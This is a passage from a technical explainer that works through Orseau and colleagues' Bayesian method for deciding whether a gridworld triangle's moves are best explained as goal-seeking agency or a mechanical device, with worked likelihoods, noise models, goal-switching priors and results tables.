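Changing the prior does not help when a pattern depends on something outside the context. In the context table, such a pattern looks partly or wholly like noise. The device explanation therefore scores worse, which favours agency even if the pattern is simple and mechanical.

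**Longer memory.** Suppose the triangle climbs a staircase across an open space by repeatedly moving right twice and then up twice. The last action alone doesn't determine the next one, since a move right is followed by another move right half the time and by a move up the other half. Over 40 moves, with 20 visits to each of two contexts, the device mixture has a log loss of 39.2 nats. If the context included the last two actions, four contexts with ten visits each would predict the pattern, with a log loss of 22.6 nats. The gap would keep growing with more moves, because a table with one action of memory can't predict the turns.

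Prediction methods with longer memories already exist. *Context Tree Switching* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) improves on a compression algorithm that combines statistics from contexts of different lengths, although it predicts only binary sequences. Other mechanical rules need something other than a list of recent actions, such as a counter that makes the triangle turn after every fifth move. McGregor and colleagues relate the physical stance to stochastic Moore machines, whose outputs depend on an internal state that changes with the inputs. That state could hold the counter, whereas a gridworld device stores only its last action.

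**A tendency to go straight.** A person would read the wall-following table as a rule to go straight when the way is clear and turn left at a wall. But the device mixture has to learn each direction separately. After watching the triangle go straight up through many empty cells, it still assigns a probability of only 1/4 to going straight the first time the triangle heads left.

The difference is considerable even on a short run, such as one circuit around the edge of a room eight cells wide and eight cells high. The circuit takes 28 moves: four turns, plus six straight moves along each side. These moves fall into eight contexts in the table, giving a total log-likelihood of −23.3 nats. If the actions were "go straight", "turn left", "turn right" and "turn back", and the context were only whether there is a wall in front, the same circuit would involve two contexts and have a log-likelihood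 of −11.5 nats. Its likelihood would be about 124,000 times higher.

The devices in the corridor example had a fixed move for each cell, but a gridworld device has no information about the triangle's position. Two junctions are the same context if the triangle enters them from the same direction with an empty cell in front. If the triangle always turns up at one and always goes straight on at the other, the device can only treat the choice as random, however often the triangle repeats the route. It can't represent "turn up at the second junction", and it can represent "move towards the blue balloon" only when the balloon is in the next cell. The agents in the same experiment don't have this restriction, because Orseau and colleagues work out their best actions from the triangle's row and column in the maze.

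## How the agent explanation is scored

To score the agent explanation in the gridworld, the observer takes each balloon in turn, works out which moves lie on a shortest route to it, and counts how many of the triangle's moves were among them. Few real systems would make the right move every time, so the observer also allows for mistakes, without knowing in advance how common they are.

### From a goal to the best actions

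Reaching the chosen balloon earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. The observer solves the planning problem for this goal by finding the value of every action in every cell. If moves always have their intended effect, the value of action a in cell s is

V(s, a) = r + γ · max V(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward for the move, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the cell the move leads to, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Each value depends on others, so the observer can start with all of them at zero and recalculate until they stop changing.

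Suppose the balloon is three cells up a corridor, γ is 0.9, and a move into a wall leaves the triangle where it is. Moving up is worth 0.9² = 0.81. Bumping into a side wall adds one step and is worth 0.73, while moving down adds two and is worth 0.66. "Up" is therefore the only best action.

Any discount factor γ between 0 and 1 would give the same answer, because a shorter route to a single reward always has a higher value. With several rewards, γ can determine whether a small reward nearby is better than a large one far away. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that an observer who assumes the wrong discount factor, or the wrong effects of actions, can in general infer a reward for which the wrong actions are best. They note that the discount factor doesn't matter when only one transition earns a reward. That paper left open whether a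 small mistake about γ would cause only a small error in the inferred reward, but *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) showed that even a slight mistake can cause a large error.

The observer has to solve the planning problem separately for every goal. This is easy for four balloons in a small maze, but not in larger worlds. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested the standard calculation on several planning tasks, including a maze of about 100,000 states with doors, keys and gems. The calculation often failed to converge even after a million iterations.

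### Allowing for mistakes

Once the observer knows the best actions, the agent's policy depends only on the error rate ε. If b of the four actions are best, the agent takes each best action with probability (1 − ε)/b and each other action with probability ε/(4 − b). This is a variant of the ε-greedy policy common in reinforcement learning.

With an error rate of 0.1, an agent in the corridor moves up with probability 0.9 and makes each of the other three moves with probability 0.033. In an open space with the balloon above and to the right, "up" and "right" both start a shortest route, so the agent takes each with probability 0.45 and takes "down" and "left" with probability 0.05 each.

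The best actions are those that would be best if the agent never made mistakes, even when it makes many. A person who often stumbles would keep away from the edge of a cliff, but this agent would walk along the edge if that were the shortest route. The gridworld has no cliffs, so a mistake there only wastes time.

Suppose that T₊ of the triangle's T moves are best actions for the goal and the other T₋ are mistakes. The probability of the whole trajectory is then

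(1 − ε)^T₊ · ε^T₋ · S

where S is the product of the shares: 1/b for each best action the triangle took and 1/(4 − b) for each mistake. S doesn't depend on ε.

### Averaging over error rates

Orseau and colleagues give every error rate between 0 and 1 the same prior weight, so the observer needs the integral of (1 − ε)^T₊ · ε^T₋ from 0 to 1. This is a standard integral, but a counting argument gives the same result. Draw T + 1 random numbers between 0 and 1, call the first one ε, and assign each of the others to one of the moves. Each of these has probability 1 − ε of being above ε and probability ε of being below it. The integral is therefore the probability that all the numbers assigned to best actions are above ε and all those assigned to mistakes are below it. The T + 1 numbers can come in (T + 1)! equally likely orders, of which T₊! · T₋! meet this condition, so

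integral = T₊! · T₋! / (T + 1)! = 1 / ((T + 1) · C(T, T₊))

Here C(T, T₊) is the number of ways to choose which T₊ of the T moves are the best actions. Multiplying the result by S gives the likelihood for the goal.

For example, suppose the triangle makes eight moves, each with a single best action, and takes the best action six times. C(8, 6) is 28, so the integral is 1/(9 × 28) = 1/252. Each of the two mistakes multiplies this by 1/3, so the likelihood is 1/2,268, or 7.73 nats. An observer who already knew the error rate was 0.25 would get 6.70 nats, so not knowing it adds about 1 nat.

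The formula amounts to Laplace's law with two outcomes, under which the next move is a best action with probability (T₊ + 1)/(T + 2). But the observer keeps one tally of best actions and mistakes for the whole trajectory, instead of separate counts for each context. An observer who has seen an agent act reliably in one part of the maze can therefore expect it to do so elsewhere. After 100 best actions in a row, having to learn the error rate has lowered the log probability of the agent's actions by 4.6 nats, compared with 12.1 nats for each context in which a device has taken the same action 100 times.

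The agent explanation scores worse when the goal allows more than one best action. Suppose that, in the 40-move staircase with its alternating pairs of moves right and up, a balloon lies more than 20 cells up and more than 20 cells to the right. Every move is then one of two best actions, so splitting the probability between them adds 40 × ln 2 = 27.7 nats. Learning the error rate adds 3.7, and uncertainty about which balloon is the goal adds at most 1.4. The total of at most 32.8 nats is better than the 39.2 for devices that remember one action, but worse than the 22.6 for devices that remember two. The goal explains the overall direction but not the regular alternation, which devices with the longer memory can predict.

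### Ten moves up a corridor

The final step is to average over goals. Each balloon has a prior weight of 1/4, so the agent mixture's likelihood is a quarter of the sum of the four likelihoods.

Suppose the triangle is already heading up a corridor and makes ten more moves up. After these moves, one balloon is still ahead and the other three are behind. "Up" is then the only best action for reaching the balloon ahead, and "down" is the only best action for reaching any of the others.

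For the balloon ahead, all ten moves are best actions, so the likelihood is 1/11. For each of the others, all ten moves are mistakes, each with a 1/3 share of the error rate, so the likelihood is 1/11 × (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 650,000. The average over the four balloons is almost exactly 1/44. Not knowing the goal lowers the log-likelihood by ln 4 = 1.39 nats, and not knowing the error rate lowers it by ln 11 = 2.40, for a total of 3.78.

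For the device mixture, all ten moves share one context, with an empty cell in front and "up" as the last action. The device formula gives 3! · 10!/13! = 1/286, or 5.66 nats. The Bayes factor is 286/44 = 6.5, and with equal priors the posterior probability of agency is 0.87.

| Moves up so far | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Bayes factor | Posterior probability of agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
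| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1/9 | 1/10 | 1.1 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 1/14.4 | 1/20 | 1.4 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 1/23.7 | 1/56 | 2.4 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 1/44 | 1/286 | 6.5 | 0.87 |

The first move doesn't favour either explanation, because both mixtures give it probability 1/4. Averaged over all error rates, an agent heading for the balloon ahead moves up with probability 1/2 and an agent with any other goal does so with probability 1/6, which gives an average of 1/4 across the goals. After that, the agent mixture learns faster, and by the end it predicts another move up with probability 11/12, compared with 11/14 for the device mixture.

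Both mixtures do far better than plain guessing, which gives the moves a probability of about one in a million. The agent mixture scores higher because its class leaves less to learn: one goal out of four and one error rate. The Bayes factor of 6.5 is modest and would change if either prior did.

### The debt to Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Orseau and colleagues took this half of their method from *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007). Earlier work had looked for a single reward function that explained an expert's behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir argued that the behaviour usually contains too little information to identify one. In their four-state example, at least three kinds of reward would explain the same policy. They therefore started from a prior over reward functions and used the expert's actions to calculate a posterior. For planning problems,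 they suggested a prior under which most states have a low reward and a few have a high one. The four balloons are an extreme case, because each goal rewards only one cell.

To compare agents with devices, an observer needs the agent mixture's likelihood, M_g, which is the total probability of the data under that mixture. Ramachandran and Amir wanted to compare reward functions with one another, so they could avoid computing this total, which is hard. Their sampling method needs only the ratio between two posteriors, and the total cancels out of that ratio. With four goals and a closed formula for the error rate, M_g is a sum of four terms, but if every cell could have any reward, it would be a difficult integral over hundreds of dimensions.

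In the gridworld, the agent knows the maze and its own position. *Agents and Devices* defines an agent more generally, as having a model of its environment that gives the probability of the next observation after any history. This model can be wrong, or it can be a mixture of possibilities that the agent updates by Bayes' rule. The goal is a utility function that assigns each history a value between 0 and 1, and the agent plans by averaging over the observations it expects.

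This can change which actions count as best. Suppose the triangle doesn't know which of two side corridors contains the balloon, and looks into the empty one first. An observer who assumes that it knows the maze would count the detour as a series of mistakes, while one who models its uncertainty might find that every move was a best action. Modelling the uncertainty requires a hypothesis about what the triangle believed at the start as well as one about what it wants, which makes the agent class larger. Work on inverse reinforcement learning often keeps the problem manageable by treating the effects of actions as known, as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does in its main analysis.

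### Agents that avoid their goal

The uniform prior on the error rate gives weight to agents that tend to avoid their supposed goal. In a cell with one best action out of four, an agent with an error rate of 3/4 chooses at random, since each action has a probability of 1/4. With a higher error rate, it takes the best action less often than chance, so a quarter of the prior weight goes to such agents. In a cell with two best actions, random choice corresponds to an error rate of 1/2, so they get half of the prior weight.

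The staircase shows the effect of this. Suppose there is a second balloon below and to the left of where the triangle started. For an agent seeking that balloon, each of the 40 moves is one of two possible mistakes. The likelihood for this goal is 1/41 × (1/2)⁴⁰, the same as for the balloon ahead, so the observer can't tell whether the triangle is competently approaching one balloon or incompetently seeking the other. In the corridor, the factor of (1/3)¹⁰ prevents this ambiguity, because an agent that errs there has three wrong moves to choose from and would be unlikely to pick "up" every time.

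Orseau and colleagues note that their policy differs slightly from the standard ε-greedy one. In the standard version, the agent chooses at random from all four actions with probability ε, so it sometimes takes the best action by accident. It never does worse than chance, and with ε = 1 it is random everywhere. They changed the definition to simplify the integral over ε. With the standard definition, the agent mixture's likelihood in the corridor would be about 1/33 instead of 1/44, and the observer could still calculate the average numerically by trying a list of error rates, as Orseau and colleagues do for agents that change goals.

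The modified class also contains no fully random agent whenever the number of best actions varies across the maze, because no single error rate then gives random choice in every cell. Random choice corresponds to an error rate of 3/4 in cells with one best action and 1/2 in cells with two. The best-fitting error rate for the triangle's random run was about 0.6, between these two values.

The published formula has a separate flaw in cells where all four actions are equally good. It gives each action a probability of (1 − ε)/4, so the four probabilities sum to 1 − ε instead of 1. The formula reserves the missing ε for actions that are not best, but there are none. If an agent is indifferent to what happens, any sequence of ten moves should have a probability of (1/4)¹⁰. The formula gives one eleventh of that, a loss of 2.4 nats. It also counts every such move as a success, which lowers the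 estimated error rate even though the agent had no opportunity to make a mistake.

The fix is to give each action a probability of 1/4 in these cells and leave the move out of the tally. The flaw probably makes little difference to the gridworld results, because in open space at most two moves bring the triangle closer to a balloon. It would matter more if the observer's list included goals for which many outcomes are equally good.

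### Boltzmann noise

Research on inferring goals more often uses a different model of mistakes, called Boltzmann or softmax noise. The probability of taking action a in state s is proportional to exp(β · V(s, a)), where V(s, a) is the value of the action and β is positive. When β is close to 0, the agent acts almost at random, and when it is very large, the agent nearly always takes a best action. The best action never has a probability below chance. Ramachandran and Amir used this model and expressly assumed that their expert was not exploring with an ε-greedy policy. They wanted an expert who was trying to maximise reward throughout.

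*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2018 paper on goals with several levels, recounts a theoretical justification for Boltzmann noise. A Boltzmann policy is the best one for an agent that starts out indifferent between its actions and can put only limited effort into finding out which are good. Orseau and colleagues chose the ε-greedy policy mainly because it is simple and widely used.

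The main practical difference is that under Boltzmann noise, serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, whereas an ε-greedy agent is equally likely to make any of the mistakes available in a cell. The rewards and the discount factor determine how serious a mistake is. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and β is 84. When the balloon is eleven cells up a corridor, a Boltzmann agent moves up with probability 0.90. When the balloon is one cell away, the agent fails to move up only about once in 2,200 tries, because the reward is less discounted and a wasted step therefore loses more value. An ε-greedy agent with an error rate of 0.1 errs equally often at both distances.

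*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses Boltzmann noise in mazes much like the gridworld, but gives the agent a small penalty for every step until it reaches its goal, instead of a discounted reward. A wasted step is then equally serious anywhere in the maze. Step penalties and discounted rewards can describe the same goal, but they give different likelihoods under Boltzmann noise, so an observer who uses it has to choose between them. For an ε-greedy agent they are equivalent, because only the set of best actions matters.

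Boltzmann noise also has no simple formula for averaging over β, because β's effect on the probability of each action depends on all the values in the cell. Researchers often fix β in advance. Ramachandran and Amir treated it as a given parameter, and a standard method analysed in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) sets it separately for each demonstrator before estimating the reward. The choice strongly affects how well a goal fits. As *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* explains, a high β fits shortest paths very well and erratic ones very poorly, while a low β fits most paths moderately well. If an observer fixed β before comparing agents with devices, this choice could decide the result. Averaging over ε removes that problem, but it includes the agents that avoid their goals.

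The noise model often matters less for inferring the goal than for comparing the agent explanation with device explanations. Skalse and Abate proved that an observer who assumes Boltzmann noise will, with unlimited data, infer a reward that implies the correct best actions, as long as the real system takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. An ε-greedy agent meets this condition if its error rate is above zero and below the chance level in every cell. The comparison with devices depends on how much probability the agent explanation assigned to the actual moves, and a poor model of mistakes lowers that probability even if it leads to the right goal.

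Both noise models treat each mistake as independent of the last, which is often unrealistic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to infer goals from ten trajectories in the maze with doors, keys and gems. The people's judgements correlated at 0.51 with those of a Boltzmann model and at 0.89 with those of a model in which the agent makes partial plans and revises them. In one trajectory, the agent turned back to fetch a second key it needed for the blue gem. The Boltzmann model still favoured the yellow gem, because Boltzmann noise makes an agent fairly likely to undo its own steps by accident.

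## Agents that change goals or plan imperfectly

An agent that changes its goal seems to make a long run of mistakes. Suppose the robot in the corridor of nine cells starts in cell 5, moves right three times, turns round one cell short of the balloon in cell 9, and then moves left five times. If its goal was the balloon in cell 1 all along, the first three moves were errors, and if its goal was the balloon in cell 9, the last five were. With an error rate of 0.1, the average likelihood for the two goals is 0.0003, a negative log likelihood of 8.12 nats. A fair coin fits the moves better, at 5.55 nats. No other error rate fits better than the coin, because the best rate is a half, and an agent with that error rate behaves like the coin.

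A person watching would probably say that the robot was heading for one balloon and then decided on the other. To express this, the observer needs hypotheses in which the goal can change.

### What people infer from a change of direction

Baker and colleagues tested how people interpret such movements. Their participants watched a dot move through a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, leaving a trace behind it. Three letters marked possible goals, and a wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. The experimenters described the dots as intelligent aliens, paused each animation partway and asked how likely each goal was. They then compared the answers with those of four models:

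- In the fixed-goal model, the agent has one goal throughout and every detour is noise.
- In the changing-goals model, the agent may adopt a new goal after any move, with a constant probability.
- In the subgoal model, the agent may visit one other place on the way to its final goal.
- The heuristic looks only at the latest move and picks the goal that the agent moved towards. Mathematically, it is the changing-goals model with the probability of a new choice set to 1.

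In the first experiment, 16 people judged the agent's current goal. In the second, another 16 saw a longer path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four paths to the same destination and predicted whether the agent would take a direct or an indirect route from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model and people's average judgements.

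| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Heuristic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the changing-goals model matched people's judgements only slightly better than the heuristic did, because all four models agreed on most displays. They differed when the wall had a gap. In one display, the agent went round the wall, although the gap would have been a shortcut to goal B. Its next moves suited A and B equally well, but people still thought A nearly twice as likely. The heuristic did not use the earlier moves, so it rated the two about equal. When the agent then stepped clearly towards B, people switched to B at once, while the fixed-goal model still favoured A. Only the changing-goals model matched people's judgements at both points.

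In the third experiment, several paths from different starting places bent through the same square. People concluded that the agent meant to visit that square and would do so again. The changing-goals model explained each bend as an arbitrary change of goal, so it predicted more arbitrary changes.

Orseau and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people often change goals midway. But the experimenters designed the paths, so the experiments are better evidence that observers readily infer such changes than that people often make them.

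### The switching prior

Orseau and colleagues adapted their treatment of changing goals from data compression. *Switching between two universal source coding algorithms* (Volf and Willems, 1998) introduced a way to change from one compression method to another partway through a sequence. Veness and colleagues later used a faster version, whose computation per symbol doesn't grow with the length of the sequence.

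The agent mixture now averages over sequences of goals instead of single goals. With four balloons and 100 moves there are 4¹⁰⁰ sequences, or about 10⁶⁰, far too many to list. But the observer needs only one weight per goal, which is the probability that the agent is pursuing that goal now. After each move t, the observer updates the weights by Bayes' rule and then allows for a possible change of goal:

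new weight = t/(t + 1) · (weight after Bayes' rule) + 1/(t + 1) · 1/N

Here N is the number of goals. The agent keeps its goal with probability t/(t + 1) and chooses again with probability 1/(t + 1). Orseau and colleagues call 1/(t + 1) the probability of switching to a different goal, but their formula spreads it over all N goals, including the current one, so with four goals a quarter of the new choices leave the goal unchanged. They note that this slightly simplifies the original rule, in which every switch leads to a different model.

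The price of this flexibility is small for an agent that never changes its goal. The probability that it makes no new choice after any of the first t moves is

1/2 · 2/3 · 3/4 · … · t/(t + 1) = 1/(t + 1)

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. Allowing for switches therefore adds at most ln(t + 1) nats, or 4.6 nats after 100 moves. A constant probability of switching would be much more expensive. The value that best fitted people's judgements in Baker and colleagues' first experiment was 0.25 per move, which could add up to 29 nats over 100 moves without a switch.

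A switch to a particular one of N goals after move t has a probability of 1/(t + 1) · 1/N, so it adds ln(t + 1) + ln N nats. With four balloons and a switch after move 20, this is 4.43 nats. In a corridor, with an error rate of 0.1, each mistake adds 3.3 nats more than a correct move would. The switch is therefore the better explanation once the triangle has made two moves that are wrong for the old goal and right for the new one.

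With four balloons, the falling probability also implies about three real changes of goal on average over 100 moves, nearly half of them in the first ten. Few agents are likely to be so indecisive at the start and so settled later, but the decreasing rate is still useful because it limits the penalty for steady agents.

### A change of mind worked by hand

The corridor robot's eight moves illustrate the update, with two goals and an error rate of 0.1. As before, the first move to the right raises the weight of the right-hand balloon from 0.5 to 0.9. The robot then keeps its goal with probability 1/2 or chooses again with probability 1/2, so the weight before the second move is 0.9/2 + 0.5/2 = 0.70. The same calculation gives the other rows.

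| Move | Weight of the right-hand balloon before the move | Probability of the move | Cost with switching (nats) | Cost with a fixed goal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, right | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2, right | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 3, right | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 4, left | 0.86 | 0.22 | 1.53 | 2.29 |
| 5, left | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 2.21 |
| 6, left | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 1.71 |
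| 7, left | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 8, left | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Total | | | 4.11 | 8.12 |

An observer who assumes a fixed goal needs three moves to the left to cancel the three to the right, and predicts badly until then. With the switching prior, a single move to the left makes the left-hand balloon the more probable goal. If the alternative to agency is a fair coin and the two explanations have equal priors, the switching prior raises the posterior probability of agency from 0.07 to 0.81. In the gridworld, it also changed the result of a run from favouring the device explanation to strongly favouring agency.

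The same prior slightly lowers the posterior probability of agency when an agent goes straight to its goal. In the earlier example, where the robot moved right four times to reach its balloon, the negative log probability of the moves under the agent mixture rises from 1.11 to 1.65 nats, and the posterior probability of agency against the 128 devices falls from 0.84 to 0.75.

### Fifty error rates instead of an integral

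The hand calculation assumed a known error rate. If the agent's goal is fixed, the observer can instead average over all error rates with a formula that needs only the total numbers of best actions and mistakes. Orseau and colleagues report that this averaging "does not seem to cooperate well" with goal switching, but they don't explain why.

When goals can change, those totals depend on which goal the agent had at each move, so each possible sequence of goals has its own totals. The observer could instead keep one tally per goal and use it to predict the next move under that goal, but the tally would then include moves made while the agent was pursuing something else. If the triangle makes 20 moves away from the green balloon and then decides to go there, the tally for the green goal already contains 20 mistakes, so the next correct move gets a probability of only 1/22. This probability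 would reach a half only after 20 correct moves.

If the error rate is known, the probability of a move depends only on the current goal, so the problem does not arise. Orseau and colleagues therefore chose 50 evenly spaced error rates from 0 to 1, ran the switching update separately for each, and averaged the 50 likelihoods. The agent keeps the same error rate when its goal changes, so what the observer learned about its reliability on the way to the first balloon still applies on the way to the second.

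The running time is proportional to the number of error rates times the number of goals times the number of moves. For four balloons and 100 moves, that is 20,000 small updates instead of 400, which a computer can still do easily. The planning problem still needs solving only once per goal.

Orseau and colleagues warn that a grid of 50 error rates may be too few after several hundred moves. For example, an agent that errs twice in 1,000 moves has an error rate of 0.002, which lies between the grid's two lowest values, 0 and 0.02. A rate of 0 makes any mistake impossible, while 0.02 would mean about 20 mistakes instead of 2. For a fixed goal, the grid then scores about 12 nats worse than the integral over all error rates would.

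Later models make the timing of a switch more realistic. Under the switching prior, the probability of a new choice depends only on how many moves have passed, but a shopper who has just picked up the last item on a list is much more likely to head for the till. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use a small neural network to estimate the probability of each goal from everything observed so far. Their model was better than the alternatives they tested at predicting behaviour that had not been used to fit it. They suggest that both biological and artificial agents switch between distinct goals, but their model assumes from the start that there are goals to find.

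An observer who can also act may detect a change of goal sooner. In *I've Changed My Mind* (2025), a robot helps a human partner whose goal may change during a task. It steers the partner towards points where their next choice will reveal the goal, while keeping to routes that suit the most probable goal.

### Agents that plan a few steps at a time

An agent may turn back because its goal has changed, or because it kept the same goal but didn't think far enough ahead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues modelled the second kind of agent for their maze of doors, keys and gems.

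Each time their agent plans, it starts with a random search budget, the maximum number of situations it will examine. The budget averaged about 38 in their main tests. The agent searches for a route to its goal, favouring options that look promising but with some randomness. If the budget runs out first, it uses a partial plan that ends somewhere promising. It carries out its plan exactly and plans again when the plan ends or something unexpected happens. Its mistakes therefore come from planning and can extend over many moves.

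An agent that plans imperfectly can also fail permanently. In one trajectory, it uses its only key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, not realising that it needed to collect two other keys first. An observer who expects competent planning would find this a strange way to pursue the blue gem. The model still identifies blue as the goal, because a short-sighted planner would tend to favour that door.

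Averaging over every possible plan is impractical, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use a sample of hypotheses, each combining a goal with a partial plan. As the algorithm observes moves, it gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted them and replaces those that predicted poorly. It extends a plan only when the observed moves reach its end, so it doesn't have to solve the whole maze for every goal in advance.

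Three-quarters of the way through a trajectory in this maze, the method ranked the true goal first in 74 per cent of cases. A standard method with Boltzmann noise did so in 33 per cent, no better than guessing among the three gems, and took about 180 times as long per step. When the researchers gave the standard method the trajectories in advance, so that it could focus its calculations on the relevant situations, it reached 80 per cent. The standard method also did better on a taxi problem with only 125 states, scoring 92 per cent against the new method's 67. Much of the new method's advantage in the maze therefore came from avoiding a very large calculation.

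Many of the test trajectories came from the same kind of planner that the method assumed, which made the task easier. But the method also did well on five people's trajectories, identifying 79 per cent of their goals in the maze at the same stage and 73 per cent in a task where they stacked lettered blocks to spell words.

Researchers have since added other limitations and richer goals. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models agents with limited memory, which can act sensibly on outdated beliefs. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) infers an agent's goals, rewards, costs and beliefs together. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) replaces the short list of goals with open-ended computer programs, which can describe subgoals and their order. It also allows for imperfect planning, both in the choice of steps and in the detailed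 movements.

When there are more hidden quantities to infer, one trajectory is less likely to separate their effects. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) addresses this by choosing environments where different settings of an agent's cognitive parameters should produce recognisably different behaviour.

### The price of flexibility

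If the observer can choose a new goal for every move, almost any behaviour looks purposeful. The robot that went back and forth between cells 5 and 6 for eight moves was a clear case of a device, but each move was a correct step if its goal switched between the two balloons every time. Whether the robot still looks like a device depends on how the observer treats these changes of goal.

| Explanation of the eight moves | Cost (nats) |
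|---|---|
| Agent, best goal for each move chosen afterwards at no charge | 0.84 |
| Device mixture | 1.39 |
| Agent that chooses a goal at random before every move | 5.55 |
| Agent with the switching prior | 8.58 |
| Agent with a fixed goal | 9.63 |

An observer who picks the goals after seeing the moves would give the robot a posterior probability of agency of 0.63. This is the same error as picking the best of the 128 devices afterwards. Averaging over all sequences of goals removes the advantage, because most sequences would have led to different moves. If the agent chooses its goal afresh before every move, this mixture predicts no better than a coin toss. The switching prior does even worse here, because it gives lasting goals a higher probability, and the robot's moves repeatedly fail to fit them.

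Baker and colleagues found the same effect in their displays. They calculated how probable each model made the agents' paths, averaging over the possible goals. In the first experiment, the log-likelihood was −641.9 for the changing-goals model, −773.6 for the fixed-goal model and −778.5 for the heuristic. The heuristic matched people's judgements almost perfectly but made the paths least probable, because an agent that can change its goal freely after every move could go almost anywhere. In all three experiments, the model that made the paths most probable also best matched people's judgements.

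*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses a similar problem without a prior over switches. It points out that rewards that can change over time introduce a new ambiguity at every step, and it looks for an explanation with as few changes as possible. The switching prior is less strict because it allows an extra change whenever the change improves prediction by more than its penalty of ln(t + 1) + ln N nats.

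Allowing for different kinds of error requires a similar penalty. If the observer considers four kinds of imperfect agent equally probable and assumes that the agent stays the same kind throughout, not knowing which kind it is adds at most 1.39 nats to the penalty. If the observer can explain one wrong turn by forgetfulness, the next by a short search and a third by a change of mind, each new reason has to lower the prior probability of the explanation. Otherwise, the observer will again classify the back-and-forth robot as an agent.

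## The gridworld experiments and their results

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on six short runs through the gridworld. They chose the triangle's moves, then scored each run under the context-table devices and under agents seeking one of the four balloons, giving the two explanations equal priors.

| Run | Device mixture (nats) | Agent mixture (nats) | Plain guessing (nats) | Posterior probability of agency |
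|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 34.66 | 0.00 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | – | 1.00 |
| Detour to the blue balloon, 66 steps | 83.53 | 72.04 | 91.50 | 1.00 |
| Following walls | 26.09 | 43.33 | – | 0.00 |
| Changing goals, with the switching prior | 64.49 | 30.30 | – | 1.00 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 138.63 | 0.08 |

The column for plain guessing, which is not in the published results, gives the negative log-probability of a run when every move has probability 1/4. It covers only the three runs whose length the paper states. In every run except the random one, the better explanation scores at least 6.85 nats better than the other, which corresponds to odds of more than 900 to 1.

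### Circles and walls

The circling triangle always makes the same move in the same context, so the device mixture soon predicts it well and beats guessing by more than 16 nats. The agent mixture does almost 3 nats worse than guessing because the triangle moves in a closed loop. Every step towards a balloon is matched by a step away from it, so about half of the moves are mistakes whichever balloon is the goal.

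One of the published figures for this run seems to be a misprint, though it doesn't change the conclusion. The agent and device scores differ by 19.47 nats, but the paper gives the corresponding log posterior as 19.40. A device score of 18.08, which the formula gives for 25 moves round a square of four cells, would make the numbers agree.

Following walls takes more contexts than circling, because the triangle has to go straight and turn in each of the four directions. The paper doesn't state the length of the run, but the device mixture's negative log probability for one circuit of a ten-by-ten-cell room would be 25.97 nats, close to the published 26.09.

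Orseau and colleagues remark that the wall-following run seems more agent-like than circling or moving at random, and that one might be tempted to say the triangle "wants to avoid walls". They think this impression fades once someone states the simple reactive rule. Their results only partly match the impression. The posterior probability of agency is about 1 in 31 million for following walls and about 1 in 270 million for circling, but 0.08 for the random run. The random run scores highest because neither explanation predicts it, so the posterior stays fairly close to the prior of one half. People who rank behaviours by how purposeful they look may be judging something other than this probability.

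The experiment also didn't test the goal of avoiding walls. The result shows that a reactive rule predicts this path much better than any of the four goals tested, all of which involved seeking balloons. Avoiding walls would probably have been a poor explanation too, since a triangle with that goal could move to the middle of the room and stay there.

### The direct route and the detour

When the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon, the agent mixture wins because it has only one goal and one error rate to learn, as in the example of ten moves up a corridor. It still needs 11.31 nats. If the route took 30 moves, learning the goal and the error rate would account for 4.8 of those nats. The rest would come from about nine cells where two moves were equally good, so the agent explanation couldn't predict which one the triangle would take.

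The device mixture needs 18.16 nats, about as many as for circling, so Orseau and colleagues call the device description of this run "still relatively simple". A direct route contains long straight stretches, which a table of reactions predicts well.

The detour is harder to explain. The triangle takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, yet the agent explanation leads by 11.49 nats, more than it does on the direct route.

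The triangle wasted 30 steps but made fewer than 30 mistakes, because each mistake wastes two steps, the wrong one and the correct one that makes up for it. Each step from one cell to the next changes the length of the shortest route to the balloon by exactly one. If the triangle never ran into a wall, it must have made 51 steps towards the balloon and 15 away from it, because 51 + 15 = 66 and 51 − 15 = 36. It therefore moved in the right direction 77 per cent of the time.

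These counts make it possible to reconstruct roughly where the agent mixture's 72.04 nats came from.

| What the agent explanation had to account for | Cost (nats) |
|---|---|
| Which of the four balloons was the goal | 1.39 |
| Which of the 66 moves were mistakes, with an unknown error rate | 37.43 |
| Which of three wrong moves the triangle made, 15 times | 16.48 |
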